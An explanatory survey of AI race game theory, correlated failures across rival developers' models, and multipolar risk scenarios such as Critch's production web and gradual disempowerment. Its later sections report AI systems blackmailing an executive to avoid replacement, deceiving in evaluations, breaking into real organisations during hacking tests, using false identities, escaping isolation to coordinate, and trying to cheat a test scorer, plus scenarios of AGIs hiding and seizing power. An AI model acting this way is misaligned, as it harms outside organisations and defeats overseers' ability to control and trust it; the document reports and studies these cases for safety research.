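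For example, suppose π is 0.8, I is 8 and H is 100. A player would rather lead than follow if AGI is worth more than 10. But the leader expects to gain from deployment only if AGI is worth more than 35, and the two players together expect to gain only if it is worth more than 60. If AGI is worth 20, the leader expects to lose 12 and the follower 20, so both try to lead. Tan calls the range between 10 and 35 the "suicide region". If H is 1,000 instead of 100, the top of the range rises to 260 and the bottom stays at 10.

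Developers who are sure they are more careful than their rivals are even keener to go first. If a player thinks its own AGI would be safe with probability 0.8 and its rival's with probability 0.6, its expected loss is 40 if it follows but only 28 if it leads, even when AGI is worth nothing to it. Tan calls this extra motive the "saviour premium". It grows with the size of the disaster, so the developer that worries most can be in the greatest hurry. Two developers can each believe they are more careful than the other, though at least one of them must be wrong.

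Tan's first remedy is a penalty that only the leader pays. In the example, a penalty of 200, twice what each player loses in the disaster, raises the point at which players rush to deploy from 10 to 60. No company could pay for twice the damage of a global catastrophe, and the courts might not survive to collect the money. Tan therefore proposes that developers put up money in advance and forfeit it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate. Even a smaller penalty would help, especially against disasters that people would survive.

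The second remedy is to share the prize. If the follower were guaranteed about 42% of AGI's value, the players would again wait until AGI was worth 60. One version is a windfall clause, under which a developer promises to give away part of any enormous profits it makes by winning the race.

Monitoring has mixed effects in Tan's account. A leader that can see its rival is years away can take its time. But a player that sees its rival is about to deploy may rush out an unsafe system first, much like the leader that drops its precautions when it knows the follower is close. Tan therefore wants to combine monitoring with sharing the prize.

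The cancellation depends on the rival deploying whatever the player does. Tan defends this by assuming that the race is already under way. Suppose instead that the rival might also wait, and that neither player loses anything if both do. In the example with V = 20, a player that waits loses 20 if the rival deploys and nothing if it doesn't, while a player that deploys loses 12. Waiting is better if the chance that the rival also waits is above 40%. The size of the disaster then matters a great deal, because a loss of 1,000 from the disaster lowers that threshold to 4%.

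Tan also assumes that only one AGI causes risk. If each system has an independent 80% chance of being safe, a second developer that deploys after its rival raises the chance of a disaster from 20% to 36%. With H = 100, this adds 16 to the second developer's expected loss, and it also spends 8 on deployment. It should stay out unless it expects to earn more than 24. If H were 1,000, that threshold would be 168. In a world with many AGIs, a bigger potential disaster can therefore discourage latecomers even if it doesn't discourage the first developer.

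### When it pays to hold back

Askell and colleagues do not assume that a race must end badly. They ask when a company would choose to develop AI responsibly if it were unsure whether its rival would do the same. Let p be the chance that the rival cooperates. The company should cooperate when

pa + (1 − p)b > pc + (1 − p)d.

Here a is what the company gets if both cooperate, b if it cooperates alone, c if it cuts corners alone, and d if both cut corners. Cooperation becomes more attractive as p, a or b rises, and as c or d falls. For example, joint safety research could raise a, and a fine for unsafe releases could lower c. Companies that cooperate on safety can still compete, just as two carmakers that both fit airbags still compete for customers.

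The philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum apply the same kind of reasoning to governments. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that racing is a mistake even for a country that cares only about itself. They begin with the payoffs that supporters of a race seem to have in mind, then revise them:

| Outcome for one country | Supporters' view | Revised view |
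|---|---|---|
| Neither country races (a) | 3 | 5 |
| Only the rival races (b) | 0 | 0 |
| Only this country races (c) | 4 | 3 |
| Both race (d) | 2 | 1 |

The supporters think each country does better by racing, no matter what the other does, as in a prisoner's dilemma. On the revised view, a country does best by holding back if the other also holds back. Game theorists call this situation a *stag hunt*, after two hunters who can catch a stag together but will each settle for a hare if they don't trust the other to help.

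Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider a two-sided race less worthwhile because it raises several risks. An AGI could escape control, its owner could use it to seize power, or a country could start a war to stop its rival from getting one. Better technical safety research mainly addresses the first risk. The others require laws and international agreements, which take time.

A race also leaves less time for the technical work. If AI improves twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each level of capability before the next arrives. Tests for dangerous behaviour are also little use if nobody will stop when a system fails them.

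They lower the value of racing alone because the winner may not be able to dominate the rest. An AGI at level 30 that could overpower a country at level 15 might still be unable to overpower one at level 29. A country that falls behind can also steal the leader's model or sabotage its data centres. In the original race model, this would mean a lower e, because losing is less frightening if the winner can't do much to the loser.

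The last change, from 3 to 5 for mutual restraint, reflects the benefits of working together on safety and reducing the danger of war. The conclusion depends on this change more than on any other. With a = 3 and the other revised payoffs, holding back is never better than racing, and it is equally good only if the country is certain that its rival will hold back. With a = 5, holding back is better when p is above one-third. With a = 3.5, the game is still a stag hunt, but p has to be above two-thirds. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against taking the exact numbers seriously, but countries could agree on the order of the payoffs and still disagree about whether to trust each other.

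They take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race. They think such certainty is unrealistic, partly because a country that races makes its rival more likely to race too. In July 2025, they argued that no race to AGI had begun, since governments were investing little in the most advanced AI, researchers still moved between countries, and many leading models were open-weight. This is better evidence about governments than about companies, which were already overtaking one another every few months.

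Countries could also threaten to sabotage any project that got too close to AGI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this might buy time, but it could become very dangerous. If data centres were too well defended for hackers to damage, the only credible threat left might be a missile strike.

Restraint can be worthwhile if the choice is repeated, even with the supporters' payoffs. Suppose two developers face the same choice with each new model, and once either cuts corners, both do so in every later round. The first to break the agreement gets 4 instead of 3 in that round, but 2 instead of 3 in every later one. A developer therefore does better by keeping the agreement if the chance of another round is always above one-half. A slow take-off helps because it gives developers many rounds. The agreement is most at risk near the end, when one more model might settle the race.

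Real developers would also have to notice when the agreement had been broken. Skipped tests are much harder to see than a new product, and companies may disagree about what they promised. Askell and colleagues add that companies can fail to cooperate unintentionally, by underestimating how much safety work a system needs. But the people who run and work for AI companies care about more than profit. Assuming they don't can be self-fulfilling, because a company that expects its rivals to be ruthless has a reason to be ruthless itself.

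### Why many competitive industries stay safe

Drug companies also want to be first to market, yet they usually test their medicines before selling them. Askell and colleagues think the best explanation is that unsafe products cost their makers money. Customers avoid them, injured people sue, and regulators impose fines or ban sales. Industries can also set their own standards. All this keeps a race to the bottom from pushing safety below a level most people find acceptable.

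In the original race model, a legal minimum for safety can raise the leader's safety above that minimum. Suppose again that D = 0.2 and e = 1, so that the leader's safety is 0.2. If the law requires everyone to have a safety of at least 0.6, the follower can no longer cut safety enough to overtake a leader whose safety is 0.8 or less. The leader can then raise its safety to 0.8, and the chance of a disaster falls from 80% to 20%. With a legal minimum of 0.8, the leader could take every precaution without being overtaken.

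The same law helps less if both systems are deployed and both must be safe. If the leader's safety is 0.8 and the follower's is the minimum of 0.6, the chance of a good outcome is 48%. A regulator that wanted a 95% chance would have to set the minimum at 0.95 even if the leader were completely safe.

Established industries have had serious failures too. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *AI Race*, give the example of the Ford Pinto, a car whose fuel tank could explode in a rear collision. By their account, Ford knew about the fault but decided that an $11 repair per car was too expensive. A jury held the company liable, but only after people had died. Hendrycks et al. also blame competition with Airbus for the hurried development of Boeing's 737 Max, which had two fatal crashes after inadequate testing and pilot training.

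Those products killed people, but their makers survived to pay compensation and change the designs. With AI, this correction is weaker when faults are hard to see or the harm falls on outsiders. A company also can't pay out more than it owns. If a disaster would do $20 trillion of damage and the company responsible is worth $1 trillion, the most it can lose in a lawsuit is a twentieth of the damage. Askell and colleagues add that AI companies can move to countries with weaker rules, and that courts may be too slow if the technology advances very quickly.

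Self-regulation has worked better in some industries than in others. American chemical companies set up the Responsible Care programme, and nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and shares good practice. Askell and colleagues report that the nuclear scheme has the better reputation, possibly because the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission monitors it and can punish operators.

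## Do rival developers' models fail in the same ways: cross-company tests, 2025 and 2026

A bank might use one company's AI to prepare its accounts and another's to check them. Suppose each misses one error in ten. If their misses are unrelated, one error in a hundred gets past both, but if they miss the same errors, one in ten does, because the second AI catches nothing the first missed.

Even if AGIs are supposed to protect people from other AGIs, a flaw that rival developers' systems share could turn them all against people at once, although one repair might also fix them all. If each system has its own flaws, developers need a separate repair for each, and the least safe system may determine everyone's risk.

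In *Homogeneity vs. heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios* (2020), Evan Hubinger, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expected advanced AIs to share their flaws, so that the first ones would be either nearly all aligned or nearly all misaligned. He reasoned that training an advanced AI costs far more than running it, so whoever trains one will probably run many copies, and that competitors would probably imitate a method that had worked instead of trying a new one. There was little evidence to check this against in 2020, but researchers have since run the same tests on rival companies' models.

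### One scenario for sixteen models

In *Agentic Misalignment* (June 2025), Anthropic's researchers tested 16 models from developers including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. In one scenario, the model managed email at a fictional company and learned from the messages that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. Nobody told the models to blackmail him, but Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

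Two OpenAI models had much lower rates, 9% for o3 and 1% for o4-mini (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*). These rates are not comparable with the rest because the researchers had to change the scenario for those two models. Anthropic had also designed the scenarios around Claude's known weaknesses. Bowman and colleagues think the results are best used as proof that models from both companies will do such things under some conditions, not as a measure of which model is worse.

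The scenario is also very artificial. A real inbox would rarely contain both evidence of an executive's affair and a plan to replace the email software, and a model may treat the scenario as a story. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of runs when it stated that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% when it stated that it was being tested. The headline rates are therefore a poor guide to ordinary use. Still, it is not reassuring that the model behaved worse when it seemed to think the consequences were real.

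The results were very different a year later. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reports re-runs of the blackmail scenario and of one in which the model could leak confidential files to a competitor. Models from every company tested clearly refused to leak the files. In the blackmail scenario, they either refused or reached a length limit while apparently moving towards a refusal.

This might be an example of one fix working for models across the industry. But the scenarios had been public for a year, so models may have learned to recognise them without becoming more trustworthy elsewhere. *Narration-of-Thought* concludes that a real test would need harder and less public scenarios.

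### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own safety tests on each other's public models. Anthropic compared GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini with Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. A version of Claude Opus 4 played the user in about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 of 80 turns. Claude also scored the conversations, usually without being told which model was being tested.

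All six models sometimes encouraged simulated users who seemed delusional. Typically, a model first suggested that the user seek help, then began encouraging them after a few more turns. Bowman and colleagues report that only o3 did not struggle with flattery. Yet in one of their examples, o3 gave a cancer patient detailed advice on collecting evidence that an oncologist was poisoning them, and never questioned the increasingly implausible story.

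The models differed more in how readily they helped with dangerous requests. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often complied, o3 and Sonnet 4 were much more cautious, and Opus 4 fell in between. OpenAI made one of the two most cautious models and both of the most permissive ones, so a customer could have told little about the risk from the company alone.

OpenAI (2025) used 13 scenarios it had developed with Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AIs for deception. The scenarios tempted a model to break a promise, for example, or to claim to have finished an impossible programming task. OpenAI ran each scenario 100 times per model and found almost no difference between the companies' models on average. Sonnet 4 and o3 had the lowest rates of deceptive behaviour, while Opus 4 with reasoning switched on and o4-mini did worse.

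Models with equal averages can still fail in very different ways. In another test, OpenAI told the models to help a student with a maths problem without giving away the answer, then tried to talk them into giving it. Sonnet 4 usually resisted appeals to authority or sympathy but was more likely to give in when told that the rules had changed. OpenAI's o3 usually resisted claims that the rules had changed but was more likely to give in to authority or sympathy. If a school required both models to agree before releasing the answer, a student would need an excuse that worked on both.

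Several prompts fooled at least five of the seven model configurations in the test. The most effective, a calm, matter-of-fact request from somebody who claimed to be a fellow tutor, fooled six. The models shared some weaknesses but not others, so the school would be safer with two models than with one, but by much less than if their weaknesses were unrelated.

Developers can also make different choices about the same weakness. When OpenAI asked factual questions without letting the models look anything up, the Claude models refused to answer as many as 70% of the time. OpenAI's o3 answered far more often, so it got more questions right but also invented more facts. On one set of short questions, o3 and both Claude models had about the same ratio of right to wrong answers. They seem to have been about equally reliable when they did answer, but the companies had trained them to behave differently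 when unsure.

Neither company tested the models on equal terms. Anthropic used software built for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors when using tools in about 6% of transcripts. OpenAI had developed almost all of its deception scenarios by looking for failures in its own smaller models. That should have made OpenAI's models look worse, so the similar averages may overstate how well Anthropic's models did in comparison.

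### When tests reached real organisations

The tests of 2025 took place in invented settings. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that AI agents had acted against real people and organisations during one of its hacking tests. The agents had to break into a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs with seven models:

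| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure the reviewer, who refused. AISI found no evidence that any of the actions had caused real harm, but it warned that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

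Mythos 5 went beyond its task in nine runs (21%), compared with 3% of runs for GPT-5.6 Sol. The runs affected one another, so those nine are much weaker evidence of a difference between the companies than nine separate failures would be. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts and materials it had left behind. Most of the 19 actions came from one long effort by a single agent.

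The other five models may not be safer either. If they went beyond their task as often as GPT-5.6 Sol did, in one run out of 35, there would still be a 28% chance of seeing no such behavior in 44 runs.

AISI blames the incident partly on its own test. A mistake in the instructions sometimes led the agents to believe they could not solve the task without going beyond its limits. Nobody had told them to avoid deceiving people or to use the internet only for downloading tools. Still, some agents behaved this way even when they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended. AISI could not establish when the agents understood they were dealing with real people. On the day AISI published its findings, a second testing organisation disclosed cases of OpenAI and Anthropic models targeting outside systems, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models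 hacking during testing* (2026).

Anthropic had already found three such cases of its own. It began checking old test records on 23 July, after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic discovered that Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model had broken into three organisations' systems, starting in April. The models used basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords, and two of the organisations told Anthropic they had not noticed, PBS reported.

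The models were supposed to attack fictional targets, but a configuration error had left them connected to the internet, according to bne IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests* (2026). All three models wrongly assumed they were still in a simulation, as Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* explains. Anthropic had left out the filters and monitoring it uses for public products, but the models had been through their normal safety training.

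Anthropic's and AISI's incidents therefore had much the same causes. In both, the testers told a capable model to break into something, removed the usual outside safeguards and left real systems within reach. A shared testing practice can make different companies' models fail alike even if the models have little else in common. Every tester can also apply the same remedy, which is to restrict internet access and watch the agents while they work.

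The frequency depended heavily on the set-up. Anthropic found six affected runs among the 141,006 it reviewed, or about one in 23,500, while AISI found ten in 122. The counts also differed in scope, because Anthropic was looking for break-ins and AISI counted any unsanctioned action. After Anthropic's announcement, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler warned that two companies' disclosures in nine days did not establish an industry pattern. AISI's report strengthens the evidence, but it involves models from the same two companies.

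### How often models make the same mistake

Researchers can measure shared mistakes much more precisely with exam questions, because thousands of answers are available for hundreds of models. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared pairs of models on questions that both had answered wrongly. Among 349 models answering 12,032 multiple-choice questions, the two models gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% if they had picked wrong options at random. In a second dataset, with 71 models, the figures were 60% and 33%.

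Two models from the same company matched more often, by 6.6 percentage points in the larger collection and 2.2 in the other. Accuracy could matter more than the company. In the collection of 71 models, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average matched 13.5 percentage points more often than two models of average accuracy.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend in 130 models. Raw agreement would have been misleading, because two models that are each right 90% of the time agree on at least 81% of questions by chance. Goel and colleagues therefore calculated

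κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

A κ of 0 means two models agree no more often than their accuracy predicts, and a κ of 1 means they always agree. Goel and colleagues divided the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with other developers' models in the same group. Average similarity rose from the weakest group to the strongest. If this continues, the leading models will become more alike in their mistakes as developers compete to build the best one.

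Some of the agreement may come from the questions, since unrelated models can choose the same plausible wrong answer. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, allowed for this when they tested 38 models on ten sets of problems. For each pair, they used the other 36 models to estimate how likely models were to choose each wrong answer. The pairs still failed together more often than expected, but only modestly, by an average of roughly 0.09 to 0.17 on a scale with a maximum of 1.

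Tieman and Markou also tried to predict which models would fail together. They gave the models 100 open-ended prompts and measured how similar the answers were with a compression program, which saves more space when two texts share patterns. The least similar pairs of models by this measure had about half as much excess shared failure as the most similar pairs. Comparing only the meaning of the answers did not reveal this difference. The link between the compression measure and shared failure was fairly weak, and they did not test whether a group of models chosen for variety would be more reliable.

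*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a much larger correlation. GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini estimated the chances of 568 events whose outcomes were already known, and the correlation between any two models' errors was between 0.74 and 0.82. But an unexpected event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. If three people who have never met each give a candidate a 20% chance and she wins, all three have the same error. To learn how much of the correlation comes from the models, researchers would have to compare it with the correlation between independent human forecasters' errors.

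For the bank, what matters is how often the checking AI misses the same errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), AIs judged which of two answers was better. The errors of leading models from different companies had a correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among Google's own Gemini models. Between a leading model and an open-weight one, it was only 0.07. If two AIs each miss a share q of errors and their misses have correlation ρ, both miss

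q² + ρq(1 − q).

With q = 0.1, about 5% of errors get past two leading models from different companies, compared with fewer than 2% for two models with a correlation of 0.07. The bank might therefore do better to check a leading model with an open-weight model than with another company's flagship, if the open-weight model was accurate enough. However, leading judges made fewer errors on this test, and greater independence among judges did not always improve the majority verdict.

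AI judges also give higher marks to models whose mistakes resemble their own, even after allowing for those models' accuracy. Goel and colleagues found this by having nine models mark other models' answers without seeing the correct ones. For example, the largest Qwen2.5 model from the Chinese company Alibaba marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct, against 67% for a Llama model from Meta, although the small Qwen model had scored lower on the multiple-choice version of the test (41% against 51%).

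Taking a vote among models does not correct a mistake that most of them share. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. A user who went by the vote would therefore have rejected an available right answer on about 14% of the questions. People who trusted the majority might likewise reject a friendly AGI's right answer if most other AGIs made the same mistake.

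*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) gives results for 67 models on 330 open-ended maths problems. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems, or 5.2%, while a calculation from the correlations between pairs of models predicted only about 2%. Studies of pairs can therefore underestimate how likely all systems are to fail together. The 5.2% figure is imprecise because it depends on only 17 problems. On a hard multiple-choice test, the models almost never all failed together, but that format makes such failures much less likely because one of the 67 models may pick the right option by luck.

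None of these results shows that the models would turn against people together, since models can make the same mistakes without having the same intentions. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) comes a little closer to separating mistakes from dishonesty. Its auditors examined 800 attempts at research tasks by eight combinations of models and supporting software. The combinations had broadly similar faults, such as poor checking of their own work, but differed most in how often they made things up. The study attributes this to differences in ability, however, so it may not measure how honest the systems were.

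### Where the likeness comes from

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* offers three explanations for the similarities between rival models but does not test them. Developers train their models on much of the same public internet, so the models learn many of the same errors and assumptions. Developers then train the models on human ratings, which can reward the same polite, agreeable manner at every company. Nearly all leading models also use the same basic architecture, the transformer.

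In Kim and colleagues' larger collection, two models gave the same wrong answer 7.6 percentage points more often if they shared a base architecture. Goel and colleagues found that similarity rose more steeply with accuracy among models trained to follow instructions, which suggests that the later stages of training contribute to the similarity. Using a different architecture did not seem to be enough to make models fail differently. Goel and colleagues regard these findings as preliminary.

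Using models from different companies doesn't guarantee that they will fail differently. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from a company called Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed. They knew of no public statement connecting the two models. Customers who can't find out where a model came from may buy a second one for safety and get almost the same system again.

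A developer can also train its model on another model's answers, which is often cheaper than paying people to write examples. The new model may copy the other's mistakes along with its skills. In *Subliminal Learning* (July 2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues found that a model can pick up a trait even from text with no visible connection to it. They gave a model a preference for owls, had it write lists of numbers, and trained a second copy of the original model on those lists. The second copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%.

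Harmful traits spread in the same way. The researchers had a misaligned model write lists of numbers, then removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. A model trained on the filtered lists still gave some violent or otherwise harmful answers to ordinary questions, a problem that reading the lists would not have revealed.

The effect generally disappeared when the two models had different starting points. A company that trains its own model from scratch should therefore be largely protected from hidden traits in a rival's text, although its model can still learn any flattery or falsehood in the text. Companies that adapt the same open-weight model are much more exposed. If one of them sells training data to the others, a flaw in its version could spread to theirs even if they check every line of the data.

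## When every system obeys its owner: Critch's production web

Even if developers fixed every flaw that those tests revealed, their AGIs might still do great harm by following orders. Two farming companies on the same river might each tell an AGI to secure as much water as possible. Without disobeying anyone, the AGIs would buy land, hire lawyers, lobby officials and drill deeper wells until the towns downstream ran out of water. A friendly AGI would care about the towns whoever owned it, but an obedient one would protect them only if its owner wanted it to. Obedient AGIs therefore continue their owners' conflicts, and may do so more effectively than the owners could.

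*If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* argues that the first AGIs will probably obey their owners, because the people in charge of AI projects like power and prefer their own values to everyone else's. Obedience may also be easier to build than friendliness, and an owner can tell an obedient system to correct its mistakes. In the essay's scenario, such AGIs spread to more and more owners until one of them orders an AGI to hide, improve itself and take over. The essay compares this to a prisoner's dilemma with many players and only one round, because the first to attack probably wins.

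The risk rises sharply with the number of owners. If each had a 1% chance of ordering such an attack in any year, the chance that at least one did so would be about 9% a year with nine owners and 63% with 100. The essay points out that the world has survived nuclear weapons so far, but only nine countries have them. It expresses the hope that the first few owners will see the danger, jointly stop anyone else from building an AGI and share the benefits widely.

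A hidden attacker would also need time to grow. Suppose it starts with a thousandth of its rivals' resources, and theirs double every year. If the attacker's resources doubled every six months, it would take ten years to catch up, and somebody would probably notice the extra power stations it needed. If they doubled every month, it would take 11 months. The essay assumes very fast growth in secret, which is less plausible in a slow take-off. But an attacker that only wanted to destroy its rivals might not have to catch up.

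### How the production web forms

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch tells a story about a *production web*, a network of automated companies that no longer needs people. Nobody in the story orders an attack.

The story begins when several technology companies sell managers software that studies a firm's cash flow, work and staff relations, then recommends more profitable decisions. Managers soon find that the software can do nearly all of their job, including settling disputes. Firms that don't automate fall behind, so the software spreads through almost every industry.

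Automated firms can negotiate faster and make more deals, and those in materials, property, construction and utilities begin to trade with one another. Robotic factories eventually allow them to operate without buying anything from companies outside the web. One firm develops an assistant for engineers, which improves the management software. Within a few years, software and robots replace all the workers at most of these firms, and the workers leave with generous retirement packages.

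At first, people do very well, because the web sells them many goods at very low prices. But the firms find human-run banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, and regulators lose the records they need to follow what is happening. Board members can't tell whether their companies are serving people or merely keeping them content. Courts can do little, because competition cases depend on showing harm to consumers, and consumers are getting low prices.

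Eventually everyone realises that the firms' objectives are incompatible with human survival. By then the factories are well defended, and people depend on them for basic needs. The firms no longer have to please anyone. They gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need and machines don't.

Critch retells the story with different details. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, some banks automate and keep the firms' business, and governments demand detailed reports. Some countries then loosen their rules to attract the firms, and their economies boom, so stricter countries have to do the same or lose influence. In the fastest version, automated trading organisations win people over with free houses in the first year and start covering the Earth with factories in the second.

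The ending stays the same because competition rewards automation no matter who takes each step. Critch calls this a *robust agent-agnostic process*. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. The group still gets there even if one person wanders off and another takes the lead. Similarly, if one company slowed down to protect people, its competitors could take over its business.

War can follow the same pattern. Critch imagines two countries that each build an AI to detect an attack and retaliate with full force. One system malfunctions and starts a war that kills everyone. Leaving the final decision to people doesn't help if the system gives them a false alarm and they have orders to retaliate. More reliable detectors would make such accidents rarer, but Critch also blames the countries' reliance on answering threats with threats.

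### Where the owners lose control

The argument depends on a step beyond automation, in which companies stop acting for their owners. Automation alone does not harm the owners, because a company with no human employees could still pay dividends, build hospitals and drop a project when its shareholders objected.

Critch's original story partly assumes this step. He writes that the companies' true objectives are opaque because training shaped them to produce successful business practices. If so, the systems were never fully obedient, and the disaster has a familiar cause, an AI pursuing the wrong goal.

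Critch has also given an explanation that relies less on a hidden flaw. In it, a board meets its automated chief executive regularly to correct its decisions, but the meetings slow the company down. The board tells the AI to manage without them. The AI warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely, and the board accepts this to keep up with its competitors. Every board would prefer that all the companies keep the meetings. This resembles the race to cut safety, but here companies are giving up supervision of AIs already at work.

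Critics reply that an AI that keeps its owners happy while leading them to their deaths is badly misaligned. A loyal AI chief executive would warn its board as soon as it foresaw the outcome. It could explain that the company's suppliers were using up the drinking water, propose an agreement with the other companies and help to draft it. Other boards and governments would hear the same warning from their own AIs, and governments already regulate companies for much less serious reasons. A few countries and companies control most advanced AI, so an agreement could need only a few parties.

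The cost of looking after people may also be too low to decide the competition. Suppose a company's growth rate is proportional to the share of profits it reinvests. If one company reinvests everything and another spends 5% on people, the second will still have grown about 6,300-fold by the time the first has grown 10,000-fold.

But supervision could cost much more than 5%, as in Sotala's example of a company that waits for its managers to approve each step. If developers can't make AIs that stay loyal without constant checking, the owners who check most carefully will be at a competitive disadvantage.

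A warning does not solve the bargaining problem either. A company whose board knows the race is deadly will still lose business if it slows down alone, and competition law may forbid it to agree with rivals on a slower pace. Critch therefore recommends working on both the AIs and the competition between companies. Developers could give AIs strong preferences against pushing people aside, and governments and companies could reduce competitive pressure to a tolerable level, although he says researchers still have to work out what that level is.

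The critics' objection is most convincing against Critch's ending, in which people run out of oxygen, because no owner wants that. It is weaker against a slower decline in which some owners grow rich while people who own very little suffer most of the harm. A loyal AI would have no reason to warn those owners about an outcome they were happy with.

### When institutions stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) extends the argument from companies to states and culture. It argues that these institutions serve people mainly because they cannot run without human work, though people also influence them by voting and by choosing what to buy. Wages make up about 60% of the American economy, and consumer spending accounts for about 70% of what it produces.

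A government that depends on its citizens' taxes has a reason to keep them productive, and soldiers may refuse to fire on their neighbours. If AIs do most of the work and policing, rulers lose both constraints. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to countries that depend on oil revenue, whose governments have less need to listen to their citizens. Norway is an encouraging exception, since it was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, but it still needs its citizens to run its courts, police and oil platforms.

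People might not notice their loss of influence, because they could be getting richer at the same time. Imagine an economy in which people's spending makes up 70% and grows by 3% a year, while AI-run activity makes up the rest and grows by 30%. After 20 years, people would be spending about 80% more, but their share of the economy would have fallen to 2%. Kulveit and colleagues call this *relative disempowerment*. It becomes *absolute* if people can no longer meet basic needs, for instance because AI-run companies outbid them for land and energy.

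One institution may not be able to protect people from another. A government could prevent poverty by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income, but its citizens would then depend on a state that no longer needed them. Companies can also use their profits to change laws and public opinion, as tobacco companies did for decades.

Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring the problem, for example by tracking AI's share of the economy and how many major corporate decisions AIs make. Governments could require human oversight of critical decisions, restrict what AIs may own, and tax AI revenue to support people and their work. AI delegates could represent people in negotiations that move too fast for them. But Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because countries that adopt them would lose growth to countries that don't. They say nobody has a concrete, plausible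 plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

In 2024, Critch estimated a 50% chance that people will gradually hand control of the Earth to AGI in a way that leads to extinction, with most of the risk falling between 2030 and 2040. He presented this as a personal belief, and few of the steps in the argument have probabilities that anyone could measure.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this kind of scenario for assuming that AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose their influence. That assumption may not hold, because people who lose their jobs can still vote and protest for some time, and they will have less money to spend on the products whose sales fund AI. A political backlash or a financial crisis could halt investment long before people became powerless. But an interruption would help in the long run only if people used it to secure their position,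 and a country that stopped alone would face the same competition when it resumed.

Friendly AGIs would offer more protection than obedient ones, because they would have a reason to defend people's influence even when no owner asked them to. Kulveit and colleagues argue that making each AI follow its designers' intentions is not enough, since the designers are responding to competition.

### Dangers that appear only in groups

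*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) sorts failures in groups of AIs by the AIs' goals. Agents with the same goal can *miscoordinate*, as when two delivery robots keep blocking each other in a corridor. Agents with different goals can come into *conflict*, as the farming companies' AGIs did. Agents can also *collude* when people need them to compete or to check one another. The paper also lists seven conditions that contribute to these failures, including selection and the difficulty of making promises that others can trust.

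They recommend testing agents together as well as separately. This is sensible but would quickly become expensive, since ten kinds of agent can form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three. A list of possible failures also does little to help regulators decide which to prevent first.

A group of agents might even reach AGI before any of its members did, a possibility that *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev et al., 2025) calls *patchwork AGI*. One agent might find data, another analyse it and a third write software based on the results, so that together they could do work that none could do alone. It would then be hard to say how many AGIs had to be friendly, because the dangerous ability would belong to a network with no single developer and no single model to test.

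Tomašev and colleagues propose confining agents to controlled markets. These markets would have rules for transactions, records that auditors could inspect, and reputations that gave agents a reason to behave well. Some would be sealed off from the human economy, and others would allow limited contact with it. But an agent is usually more useful when it can deal with the outside world, so owners would want to loosen the restrictions, and agents might find their own ways around them.

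### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

Agents found such an opening at OpenAI in July 2026. The company was running tens of thousands of agents on a hacking test and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI gave three outside investigators access to the records. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could cheat it.

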